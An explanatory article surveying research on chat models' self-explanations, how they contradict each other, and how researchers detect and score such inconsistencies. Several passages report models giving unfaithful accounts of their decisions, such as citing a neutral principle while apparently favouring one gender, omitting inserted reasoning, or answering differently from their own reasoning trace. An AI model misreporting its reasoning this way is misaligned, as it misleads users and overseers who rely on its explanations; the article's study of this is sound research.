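# Contradictory self-explanations from chat models, and multi-agent designs for explaining AI decisions

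## How chat models produce explanations of their own answers

A chat model is a program that answers questions and follows instructions in ordinary language; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. A user who asks a chat model why it gave an answer will get a reason, usually a fluent and sensible one, which researchers call a self-explanation. The same model may give conflicting reasons at different times, or give reasons for two similar cases that cannot both be true. One proposed remedy is to have a separate component produce the explanations. Whether that helps depends on what a self-explanation is, and therefore on how chat models generate text.

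### One token at a time

Every chat model is built on a language model, which takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of "So long and thanks for", where the next token has a probability of 0.44 of being "all", 0.33 of being "the" and 0.15 of being "your". To write a reply, software picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In the example, adding "all" raises the probability of "the" to 0.77. This process repeats until the reply is complete, so each token depends on the user's prompt and everything the model has already written in reply.

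How the software picks matters too. It can always take the most probable token, which is greedy decoding, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is sampling. The slides for the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture continue "The city of Paris is" both ways. Greedy decoding yields "the capital of France", while sampling from the full distribution yields "accordion Tuesday gravel". Most systems settle somewhere between, often with a setting called temperature. If the model gives token $w$ a raw score $z(w)$, then at temperature $T$ its probability is

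$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{z(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{z(w')/T}}$$

Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between token probabilities, and raising it narrows them. In the textbook example, "all" is 1.33 times as probable as "the"; at half the temperature, it would be about 1.78 times as probable. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

A chat model produces a self-explanation through the same loop that produced its answer. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) describes how open chat models join the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into one long text, with a label in front of each. When the user types "why?", the word is added to the end of that text and the model continues from there.

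### A review of a Chicago hotel

Researchers have long studied explanations through the task of deciding whether a hotel review is genuine or fake. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half written by verified travellers and half invented by crowd workers. In an earlier experiment, described in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) showed participants a review that calls the Omni Chicago Hotel "in one word, dreadful". The reviewer complains of waiting three and a half hours for a room and of beds made once in a week, and mentions Chicago three times.

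*On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) reports that people are 53 to 62% accurate at this task, where guessing would score 50% on a balanced set. The four chat models that Qu and colleagues tested without any help did about as badly, at 55 to 67%, though stronger models have appeared since. On F1, a measure that combines how many fakes a system catches with how many of the items it flags are actually fake, the chat models scored between 0.30 and 0.59. A logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up a learned weight for each word, scored 0.88. Because people are so inaccurate at this task, a reader has little hope of checking a chat model's verdict by eye, and it is tempting to rely on the model's stated reason instead.

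A chat model might label a very negative review "deceptive" and, when the user asks why, reply that the complaints sound exaggerated and lack concrete detail.

### The order of answer and explanation

In that exchange, the model gave its answer before its explanation, an order Huang and colleagues call predict-and-explain. An explanation that follows its answer is a post-hoc explanation. The word "deceptive" is already in the text when the model writes its reason, so the reason can depend on the review, the question and the label, but it cannot have influenced the label. If the random draw had produced "genuine" instead, the model would have continued from that word, very likely with a reason to believe the reviewer.

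*Usable XAI* (2024), a survey of explanation methods for language models, suggests that this dependence on the label can make post-hoc explanations more faithful. That seems too generous, because the dependence makes a reason fit the label without tying the reason to whatever produced the label.

Explain-then-predict reverses the order. The model first writes about exaggeration and missing detail, then generates a label. The label now depends on text that includes the reason, so the reason can influence it. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to work step by step before answering, relies on this and often raises accuracy on problems such as school mathematics. However, the label doesn't have to follow from the reason, and the order alone doesn't show how much the reason influenced it.

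Huang and colleagues compared the two orders, label first and explanation first, by having ChatGPT label 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model was right 92% of the time when it gave only a label, 88% when it gave a label and then scored every word for importance, and 85% when it gave the scores first. Each percentage point is one sentence, so the gap between the two orders is too small to support a conclusion. The drop from 92% to 88% is also small, but it is more curious because the explanation came after the label and could not have affected it. The prompt, however, now included a request to explain. Huang and colleagues conclude that one model under two prompts is in effect two models. If so, asking for an explanation in advance can change the answer being explained.

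Many current chat models follow a longer version of the second order, writing a reasoning trace, often hundreds or thousands of tokens long, before the answer. For the hotel review, the trace might weigh the tone, the repeated hotel name and the missing details for several paragraphs before the reply gives a label and a one-sentence reason. Both the label and the reason can depend on the whole trace, but the user rarely gets to read it. Anthropic states in *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, that its service never returns the raw trace. The service offers a summary written by a different model, but on recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, it does so only if the developer requests it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and makes a summary optional, according to *Reasoning models*, its guide for GPT-5.5. In the guide's example, about the capital of France, the summary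 has several sentences about keeping the reply brief and perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm, and the answer is one short sentence.

Such a summary is a third text, separate from the trace and the reply. It depends on the trace but does not affect the reply, and in Anthropic's system the model that answered never receives it.

If the user asks "why?" in a later message, the reasoning trace may be gone. OpenAI's guide shows a conversation in which the messages carry over from turn to turn while the system discards the reasoning. For the company's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers to drop the reasoning from earlier turns once the model has delivered a final answer. The later explanation is then post-hoc, since the model has the review and its own label but none of its earlier reasoning. With Anthropic's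 interface, developers send back an encrypted copy of the full reasoning with the conversation, and the server can restore it to the prompt. On several of Anthropic's models, though, a request to spell out the internal reasoning in the reply may be refused. A reader who has only the sentence about exaggerated complaints cannot tell which of these arrangements produced it.

### Correct, plausible, faithful

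It is easy to confuse whether the label on the dreadful hotel review is right with whether the reason given for it convinces people. The right label depends on who wrote the review, which the researchers who assembled the collection know. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) calls an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning and understanding. Plausibility varies with the audience. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a doctor may spot the flaw in a medical explanation whose terminology impresses a layperson.

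The remaining question is whether the reason is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the label. This is by far the hardest question to settle because researchers have no correct answer to check the reason against. They have to use experiments to infer why the model wrote "deceptive".

Suppose the model labelled the review fake because it mentions Chicago three times. The reply about exaggerated complaints is then plausible but unfaithful, even if a crowd worker did invent the review and the label is right. A reply citing the repeated city name would be faithful, though most readers would find it baffling, and it would still be faithful if a real traveller wrote the review and the label was wrong. Exaggeration might be a good reason to distrust the review, but it would not be the reason the model chose this label.

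Some evidence suggests that explanations that look more plausible to people can be less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit an input to change their own decision, and counted an edit as faithful if the decision did change. Larger models did better. But prompts that guided the model with a rationale produced less faithful edits, even though those edits were smaller and closer to the evidence people pick out.

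### Scoring the words

The suspicion about "Chicago" comes from feature attribution, a family of methods that give each part of an input a number for its contribution to the output. The simplest version for text is occlusion: delete a word, run the model again and record the change. If $f(x)$ is the model's output for the review $x$, say its probability of "deceptive", and $x_{-w}$ is the review without the word $w$, the score is

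$$a(w) = f(x) - f(x_{-w})$$

In occlusion, if deleting "dreadful" lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.6, the word scores 0.2. This doesn't measure how words work in combination. LIME therefore deletes many random subsets of words and fits a linear regression to the results, while SHAP divides the credit among words using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. All three methods require running the model repeatedly. Huang and colleagues' LIME explanations needed an average of 183 altered inputs and took about 20 minutes each.

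In a logistic regression, the learned weights give the scores directly, and in the hotel data "Chicago" is a strong sign of a fake review. Qu and colleagues suggest that people who invent reviews tend to mention prominent names. City names were also among the strongest signs in reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles. This finding is about the simple classifier, and the example above only supposes that a chat model relies on the same word. Still, the "Chicago" result illustrates that attribution doesn't explain why a word matters. When Qu and colleagues showed eight people only the influential words, all eight were confused and made up their own, often wrong, theories about why those words mattered.

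A chat model can also write out attribution scores when asked, but it generates them as tokens, like the rest of its text, without deleting words and measuring the effect. In the film-review experiment, sentences averaged 18.2 words, but the explain-first version used only 2.72 different scores per sentence, with round values such as 0.5 and 0.75.

### Agents, and the people who need reasons

An agent is a system that uses a language model to take actions as well as write text. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which the model receives an observation, writes some reasoning and calls a tool such as a search engine or a database. The result becomes the next observation, and the agent updates its record of the task's progress. An agent that moderates reviews on a booking site might look up a reviewer's other posts, compare the dates, label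 the review and hide it. A multi-agent system contains several agents that exchange messages or hand each other subtasks. For example, one agent could collect the account history, another could label the review, and an explanation agent could have the sole task of explaining the decision.

A run of many steps needs a different kind of explanation than a single label does. On two sets of agent tasks, Chaduvula and colleagues found that attribution scores could show which kinds of behaviour were associated with success across many runs, but could not reliably show what had gone wrong in a particular run. Reading the log of each run could reveal what went wrong. For instance, losing track of the state of the task was 2.7 times as common in failed runs, although a language model read the logs, so that figure includes its mistakes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*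 (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) advises developers to log an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning traces, including rejected plans, and to give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them.

People want explanations for different purposes. If a travel site uses a system to label reviews as genuine or fake, a traveller wants to know whether to trust the label before booking. The site's operator has to decide which cases to send to a human moderator, and the developer wants to find out why the system keeps labelling honest guests' reviews as fake. A guest whose review was removed may want to contest the decision, perhaps with a regulator's help.

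A reason can be of some use to the traveller even if it isn't what produced the label. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating self-explanations as arguments for a person to weigh, and anyone can reread the review to check whether the complaints sound exaggerated. A developer, however, needs to know what actually produced the label. If the label depended on the city's name but the stated reason was exaggeration, changing how the model handles exaggeration won't fix the fault. An operator who sends only weakly argued cases to a moderator will also miss wrong labels that are well argued.

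## When two explanations contradict each other

A reader who has only one explanation for the label on the hotel review has nothing to check it against. But if the model writes in one explanation that the complaints are too vague to be real, and in another that they are suspiciously detailed, the reader can see the conflict without knowing what actually produced the label.

### What counts as a contradiction

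*Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) defines two explanations as inconsistent if they give "contradictory arguments about the instances and predictions that they aim to explain". An instance is one input, such as a picture with a question about it, and a prediction is the model's answer. In the paper's example, a model answers yes to "Is there an animal in the image?" because there is a dog in the image, and no to "Can you see a Husky in the image?" because there is no dog in the image. The reasons contradict each other, although the answers are compatible, since a picture can show an animal that isn't a Husky.

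The two explanations conflict because both are about the same picture. Camburu and colleagues therefore divide each input into a fixed context, here the picture, and a variable part, here the question. "There is a dog" and "there is no dog" contradict each other only if they describe the same picture. But "A woman is a person" and "A woman is not a person" are general claims, so a model that gives both has contradicted itself even if the two inputs had nothing in common.

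It isn't always obvious how much belongs to the context. *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical passenger who asks a self-driving car why it stopped and is told that the traffic light is red. The passenger rewords the question and is told that the light is green. The replies contradict each other if they concern the same moment, but lights change, so the context has to include the time as well as the place.

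Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, use a broader test. They call two responses incompatible if no single agent "could sincerely stand behind both", which covers advice, values and self-descriptions as well as factual claims. They also give two reasons why even a coherent model might vary its answers. The question may be ambiguous. For example, "Is this review fake?" could be about whether the writer stayed at the hotel or whether the writer exaggerated. The model may also be indifferent, because it has to pick an option and nothing favours any of them. Both problems also apply to explanations. If two reasons weigh about the same and a user asks for the main one, a model could name either without being confused.

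### Kinds of contradiction

Running the same prompt more than once can produce contradictory explanations. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, put 270 questions from real users to five models, ten times each. One question was whether HTTPS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, makes a site safe. Claude 4.7 answered in one run that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and validation of the site's domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Both replies scored at least 9 out of 10 for quality, so a user who saw just one would have had little reason to doubt it.

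Changing how the user asks can have a similar effect. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compared how models explained their decisions about whether two database records describe the same thing when given different prompts. When the explanations scored how much each field mattered, ChatGPT-5's rankings of the fields had an average Kendall correlation of about 0.6 across prompts. If there are no ties, this means that two rankings agree on the order of about 80% of field pairs, on average, and reverse the other 20%. A reversed pair is a contradiction, because the name cannot matter both more and less than the address for the same decision.

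Contradictions can also arise between related inputs. *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that explains why sparrows can fly with "all birds can fly", then answers "no" when asked whether penguins can fly. Strictly, the explanation conflicts with an answer, not with another explanation, since the model gives no reason for the "no". But any sensible reason would contradict "all birds can fly", because penguins are birds.

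*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) contains a more troubling example. The researchers gave models moral dilemmas about a car that must either continue straight or swerve. In one, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the genders were swapped, the same principle would have meant going straight again, but GPT-5.2 swerved into the men. The four men die in both versions, which fits a preference for sparing women better than a rule against acting. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. Each model answered each scenario only once, so chance could explain a single reversal. However, the researchers also sampled two open models repeatedly and concluded that randomness did not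 cause most of the unfaithfulness they measured.

Sometimes a model cites the same evidence for opposite answers. In *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, Zhao and Daumé (2025) give an example in which GPT-4 explains both why a hotel review is truthful and why it is deceptive by saying that it uses a lot of positive language. Both explanations may describe the review accurately. They conflict only in their unstated premises about whether positive language is a sign of honesty or of fraud. Camburu and colleagues describe a film recommender with the same fault. It tells a user that one film is a bad choice because it is a horror film, and that another is a good choice for the same reason. To catch contradictions like these, someone has to write out the missing premise.

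The last kind is a conflict between the explanation a user sees and the model's reasoning trace. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, tested small open models whose traces anyone can read. In one example, the model wrote in its trace that its result wasn't among the options of a multiple-choice question and attributed this to a typo or a miscalculation. Its reply left this out and presented option A as the correct answer based on the information provided. The trace and the reply can also end in different answers. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), Qwen3-32B was asked an anatomy question and then "Are you sure?". It worked through the options again in its trace and concluded C, but answered D in its reply. Users of commercial services will rarely catch this kind of contradiction, because the companies withhold the raw trace.

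### Reasons that differ without conflicting

Two different reasons for one decision need not be inconsistent. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, uses a made-up formula for credit scores that makes this easy to see:

$$\text{score} = 850 + 2.5\,H - 15\,I - 4\,D - 100\,U$$

Here $H$ is the length of the applicant's credit history, $I$ the number of recent credit inquiries, $D$ the number of late payments and $U$ the fraction of available credit in use. Suppose an applicant has $H = 10$, $I = 5$, $D = 0$ and $U = 0.75$. The score is 850 + 25 − 75 − 0 − 75 = 725, and the lender requires 750. One explanation for the rejection is the number of inquiries, and another is the credit in use. Both are right, because each factor lowered the score by 75 points and removing either one alone would have raised it to 800. The explanations would conflict only if each were given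 as the sole reason, or the more important one.

A single decision can have several adequate explanations, so a model that gives a different one each time may be incomplete without being inconsistent. This is a weakness in any test that only checks whether the reasons match. A word like "mainly" can also create a contradiction. "The review is vague" and "the review is exaggerated" can both be part of the truth, but "mainly because it is vague" and "mainly because it is exaggerated" cannot.

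Li makes a related point with five models trained on data from the credit formula. All five had low error, but SHAP attribution scores ranked credit in use above late payments for three of them, as in the true formula, and below late payments for the other two. This is not inconsistency as Camburu and colleagues define it, because their definition concerns explanations from one model. Each set of scores could accurately describe its own model.

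Some pairs differ only in how much they include. When a user asked about file permissions on Linux, two runs of Gemini 3.1 recommended the same default settings, but only one of them advised stricter settings for private data. Kim and colleagues classify this as a difference in specificity, which seems right, since one person could give both answers. The difference still matters to the user, who might end up with less protection.

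Omissions are similar. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers changed models' answers by inserting reasoning into their traces. When asked to explain the changed answers, the models left out the inserted reasoning in over 90% of the cases with the most extreme hints. This is a serious failing but not a contradiction, which would require the model to deny that the inserted reasoning had played any part.

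It is harder to decide how charitably to read the explanations. It seems better to take them as an ordinary reader would, because an inventive reader could reconcile almost any pair. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) describes a task in which a model has to think of an explanation that makes two apparently contradictory statements compatible. One could reconcile the penguin case this way, by supposing that "all birds can fly" was a loose way of saying that birds typically can. But someone who took "all birds" literally would have expected a "yes" for penguins, and would only have thought of the looser reading after the "no".

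Software that measures how similar two explanations are cannot reliably replace these judgements. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) reports that when DeepSeek answered the same 44 questions about one paper eight times, its justifications varied more than its factual answers, with an average similarity of 0.551 against 0.921. But the measure compares the general meaning of two texts, so the lower score may only mean that DeepSeek gave different true reasons. High similarity does not guarantee agreement either. Jang and colleagues got both "A dirt bike is a motorbike" and "A dirt bike is not a motorbike" from one model, and the two sentences differ by a single word.

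For this reason, *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) breaks each reasoning trace into separate claims and uses another model to estimate whether each claim implies its counterpart and vice versa. Paraphrases imply each other, so they count as close. Contradictory claims count as distant, but so do unrelated ones, since neither implies the other. A low score therefore identifies pairs that might be contradictory, but someone still has to read them to find out.

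### Searching for contradictions

The first systematic search, by Camburu and colleagues, used a small model built before chat models existed. Its task was to read two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The model wrote an explanation first, and a separate network then chose the label from the explanation alone. The search kept the premise fixed as the context and looked for new hypotheses that would make the model contradict its earlier explanation:

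1. Train a second model to work backwards, so that it takes a premise and an explanation and writes a hypothesis that might have led to that explanation.
2. Take an explanation from the original model and generate statements that contradict it. One way is to delete "not". Another is to move the content into a sentence pattern typical of a different label, so that "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
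3. Give each contradictory statement, along with the original premise, to the backwards model, which writes a new hypothesis.
4. Run the original model on the premise and the new hypothesis, and check whether its explanation matches one of the contradictory statements word for word.

One premise described a man snowboarding in midair. For the original hypothesis, "A guy is outside in the snow", the model's explanation was that snowboarding is done outside. The search then produced the hypothesis "The guy is outside", which the model labeled a contradiction of the premise because "Snowboarding is not done outside".

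Starting from 9,824 test items, the search found 1,044 pairs of inconsistent explanations, of which 540 were distinct. Camburu and colleagues inspected 100 of the distinct pairs and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic, for an estimated 443 distinct, realistic pairs, or roughly 4.5 per 100 test items. This probably undercounts the contradictions the model could produce, because the search required an exact match and would have missed any that were worded slightly differently. The researchers also tried three times to find contradictions by hand and found none, so although the model could contradict itself about very simple facts, someone reading its explanations was unlikely to notice.

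Jang and colleagues made the search much faster. Using ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, they generated contradictory statements by adding or removing "not", swapping adjectives and adverbs for their opposites, and replacing the last noun with an unrelated one. On WT5-base, a later model, their method took 40 minutes and found inconsistencies for 12.88% of test items, while the original method took ten days and found them for 2.19%. Some pairs are less convincing than others. For example, "the sun produces heat and light" and "the sun produces heat and darkness" contradict each other only if each is meant as a complete list, though the second is plainly absurd.

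Good ratings for a model's explanations don't guarantee that the explanations are consistent, which matters because developers usually judged such models by their ratings. On commonsense questions, human raters gave WT5-base's explanations 0.55 out of 1 and those of another model, CAGE, 0.43, yet Jang and colleagues' search found contradictions on 0.95% of items for WT5-base and only 0.42% for CAGE. On the premise-and-hypothesis task, the better-rated model was also the more consistent one. With only one comparison in each direction, the results don't support a stronger conclusion.

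Chen and colleagues measured how often a model's later answers matched what a reader would expect from its explanation. They had GPT-4 write follow-up questions and used a language model to play the reader. Llama 2, an open chat model from 2023, gave the expected answer to 76.1% of related questions, averaged over seven datasets. It did slightly worse, at 73.7%, when the original question was merely reworded. In one case, it explained an answer by saying that TV shows are typically cancelled after three seasons, but none of its answers to the follow-up questions fit that claim.

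### Scoring an explanation against its own answer

These searches all need a second input or a second run, but an explanation can also conflict with the answer it comes with. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) had models judge whether programs met their requirements and used GPT-4o to check whether each rationale supported its verdict. On one benchmark, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave 141 rationales that either contradicted the verdict or were too unclear to support it. That fell to 97 when the model also had to propose a repair. For GPT-4o, adding the repair raised the count from 10 to 17, so the extra step did not help every model, and both of these models are now old.

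Zhao and Daumé turned this idea into a number, which they call prediction-explanation consistency, or PEX. It asks how far reading the explanation moves the model towards the answer that the explanation is supposed to support. Let $q$ be the question, $a$ the model's answer, $\neg a$ the opposite answer and $e$ the explanation, and let $M$ stand for the probabilities the model assigns. Then

$$\text{PEX}(e) = \log\frac{M(a \mid q, e)}{M(\neg a \mid q, e)} - \log\frac{M(a \mid q)}{M(\neg a \mid q)}$$

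The first term is the log-odds of the answer after the model reads the explanation, and the second is the log-odds before. Suppose a model gives "deceptive" a probability of 0.80, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the probability falls to 0.75 after the model reads its own explanation, the odds are 3 to 1 and PEX is $\ln 3 - \ln 4 \approx -0.29$, which means the explanation is slight evidence against the label. If the probability rises to 0.95, the odds are 19 to 1 and PEX is $\ln 19 - \ln 4 \approx +1.56$. Zhao and Daumé count scores below 0 as inconsistent and scores above 2 as consistent, so the second explanation falls in between. It would have to raise the probability to about 0.97 to count as consistent.

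By Bayes' rule, PEX also equals the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to write this explanation for $a$ than for $\neg a$. This explains the GPT-4 example. If a model is equally likely to write "uses a lot of positive language" after "truthful" and after "deceptive", the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the explanation favours neither label. In practice, Zhao and Daumé use the version with the answer's probabilities, because the probability of a whole explanation is harder to estimate and depends on its length.

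Zhao and Daumé applied PEX to three open models on hotel reviews and Amazon product reviews. The share of explanations that scored below zero was 61.7% for Yi-1.5, 75.4% for Llama 2 and 85.6% for Mistral 7B. These figures may overstate the problem. The models had first been trained to label such reviews, reaching F1 scores of 93% or more, and a model trained this way is often extremely confident before it is given any explanation. If its probability for the label drops from 0.999 to 0.99, PEX is about −2.3, although the model still gives the label a very high probability. Mistral's average score on the hotel reviews was −5.6, which would correspond to a fall from 0.999 to about 0.79. So a score well below zero can mean that the explanation supports the opposite label, or only that some extra text made an overconfident model less sure.

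The scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. Across three wordings, the Kendall correlation between scores was moderate to strong by Zhao and Daumé's standards, but for one pair of wordings on Mistral it was only between 0.21 and 0.33. At the middle of that range, two wordings would put about 64% of pairs of explanations in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. PEX is therefore better suited to comparing large sets of explanations than to judging a single one. It also requires the model's probabilities, so it can't be used on systems that return only text.

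### How often newer models contradict themselves

Studies from 2026 suggest much lower rates, although they measure different things.

| Study | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | A security question on which ten replies do not, on average, support one another | GPT 5.5: 3.0%; Gemini 3.1: 5.6%; Claude 4.7: 7.8% |
| Mayne and colleagues | An explanation that leads all five observer models to mispredict the answer to a related case | Gemini 3 Flash: 5.8%; Claude Opus 4.5: 6.4%; GPT-5.2: 7.7%; Gemini 3 Pro: 7.8% |
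| Graham and colleagues | A question on which 20 replies take more than one incompatible position | 6% to 29%, depending on the model (Claude and OpenAI models) |

The failure rates from Kim and colleagues could overstate or understate how often models contradict themselves. They count differences in specificity as failures, along with contradictions, which could make the rates too high. But the score is an average over all 45 pairs of replies to a question, and a single contradictory reply affects only nine of them, so a question can pass even when one reply in ten contradicts the rest. Consistency is also a poor indicator of quality here. Llama 4 was the most consistent of the five models, with a failure rate of 2.6%, but gave the worst answers.

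Graham and colleagues chose 175 questions that were clear and either had high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could easily explain a change of position. A single stray reply out of 20 is enough for a question to count, so even the high end of their range is less alarming than it looks. On average the models held the equivalent of only 1.06 positions per question. Models that researchers had trained further on narrow and harmful material were less consistent. When asked to describe itself 20 times, a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 gave one. Models might well also do worse when asked "Why did you give that answer?", which is a much less clear-cut question than most of the 175.

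The study by Mayne and colleagues is the most relevant because it is about models' explanations of their own decisions. The smallest models did worst, at about 15% for Qwen3 0.6B. A failure in this study means that the explanation misled observers about a related case, as with the swerving car, and does not necessarily include an outright contradiction.

Another difficulty with tests on related cases is deciding whether the change to the case should matter. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026) rates changes from 0 to 3 by how far they disturb the original reasoning and shift support to another answer. The paper applies this scale to a collection of altered reasoning steps that earlier researchers had used to test whether models change their answers when their reasoning changes. More than half of the alterations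 rated only 0 or 1. A model that kept its answer after such a change would seem to be ignoring its own reasoning, even though it had no good reason to answer differently.

A model can also give the same answer every time but different reasons for it. *The Stability Trap* (2026) examined language models that check whether a text follows its instructions. Over repeated runs they gave the same verdict more than 99% of the time, but for some kinds of instruction the evidence they cited varied widely. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) had models choose between pairs of profiles and report what had driven the choice. Exact agreement across repeated samples and prompt variants was uncommon. Some of that variation is surely harmless, like the two correct reasons for refusing the loan, and neither result gives a rate of contradiction. But an operator who checks only whether the verdict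 stays the same would miss the variation.

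## Why one model gives conflicting explanations

When a model gives two conflicting explanations, either its decision varied or only its account of the decision did. If a model labels a hotel review fake on Monday and genuine on Tuesday, its reasons will probably conflict, but each could accurately describe how it decided that day. If it reached the same label in the same way both times, two conflicting accounts of how it did so cannot both be accurate. Making the model's decisions more consistent would not fix this second problem, which needs a different remedy.

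### When the decision varies

The simplest cause is sampling. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave two open models a twenty-line equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about how many entries of a certain kind it contained. The sampling settings often excluded the less probable answer. When they left the false answer possible, about one reply in five was false, and this happened even when the model had given the true answer a higher probability. A user who asked such a question twice could get a yes and a no, even though the model's probabilities were the same both times.

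In theory, a temperature of zero prevents this variation because the software always takes the most probable token, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. In practice, hosted models can still vary. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On a hosted service, that order can depend on the hardware and on how the server groups requests. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and all the text after it may change too. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, cites earlier findings that accuracy can vary by a few points between repeated runs at fixed settings. Reasoning models vary the most, since an early difference can grow over a long reasoning trace. Some of them don't accept a temperature of zero, and GPT-5 doesn't let users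 set the temperature at all, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

In the same paper, GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 requirements three times. The success rate was close to 96% every time, but for 10 of the requirements the number of valid test cases changed between runs. So a stable average can hide changes in individual answers, which are what users ask about. But different text doesn't always mean a different decision. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 versions of the code in each experiment at temperature zero. All were correct and differed only in details such as variable names and comments.

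A model that gives the same decision every time a question is repeated may change it when the question is reworded. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that even removing a comma can change a model's output. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of gene statistics and asked for the top 20 genes, using two similar prompts. Each model's list barely changed across ten runs of the same prompt. Between the two prompts, the lists had a Jaccard similarity (the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in both lists) of 0.74 for GPT-5.2, which corresponds to 17 shared genes, and only 0.08 for Gemini, which corresponds to 3. Claude's lists matched exactly, but in a separate ranking test it returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table, so its consistency is weak evidence that its answers are correct.

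Riasat's two prompts differed slightly in emphasis, one on statistical significance and the other on the size of the effect, so part of Gemini's change may have been a reasonable response to a different request. But a user who rewords a question may not realise that the emphasis has changed. If Gemini had explained both lists, the two explanations would have been justifications for almost entirely different genes.

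### When asking for a reason changes the answer

Asking a model to explain its answer can change the answer, as Huang and colleagues' film-review experiment suggested. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, studied this effect with 20 models and three pairs of gambles. In one pair, the model could take an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a certain 3,500. The gamble pays 0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000 on average, so a player who cares only about the average payoff would take it. The prompt asked for the choice alone, the choice with one brief sentence of explanation, or the choice with a brief mathematical explanation. The researchers ran each version ten times and measured how closely each model's choices matched such a player's.

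The effect depended on the type of model. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, generally moved closer to the ideal player when they had to add a sentence, and often moved away again when they had to add mathematics. But Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from the ideal player with both kinds of explanation. More than half of the models trained for mathematical reasoning, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, hardly changed. Among the rest, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the conversational pattern, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo3-32B-Think changed only when they had to add mathematics.

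Asking for mathematics helped less than asking for a sentence, which is odd because the problem takes only a multiplication or two. Ge and colleagues suggest that models without mathematical training may become wordier without becoming more rational. The conversational models' choices also depended on the order of the two options and on whether the amounts were gains or losses, so the request for an explanation was only one of several details that could change them.

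*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters if a model explains before or after choosing, which Ge and colleagues did not test. Three open models answered survey questions about affordable housing in the role of an American with a given political party and housing situation, such as a Republican with a mortgage. Each model gave 360 answers in each of three formats: a choice alone, a choice followed by a brief reason, and a brief reason followed by a choice. The table gives the share of answers that differed from the matching choice-only answer.

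| Model | Choice, then reason | Reason, then choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

The temperature was 0.7, so some of these differences come from ordinary sampling. Sampling can't explain much for Qwen and Gemma, because their answers hardly changed when the choice came first. Giving the reason first also pushed both models towards less support for the housing. The evidence for Phi-4 is weaker because its answers changed often in both formats. With the reason first, 15.3% became less supportive and 14.4% more supportive, which looks more like noise than an effect of reasoning. All three models also mentioned distance more often when the reason came first, by 32 percentage points for Qwen. Someone who asks for the reason first in one conversation and second in another could therefore get a different answer as well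 as a different reason.

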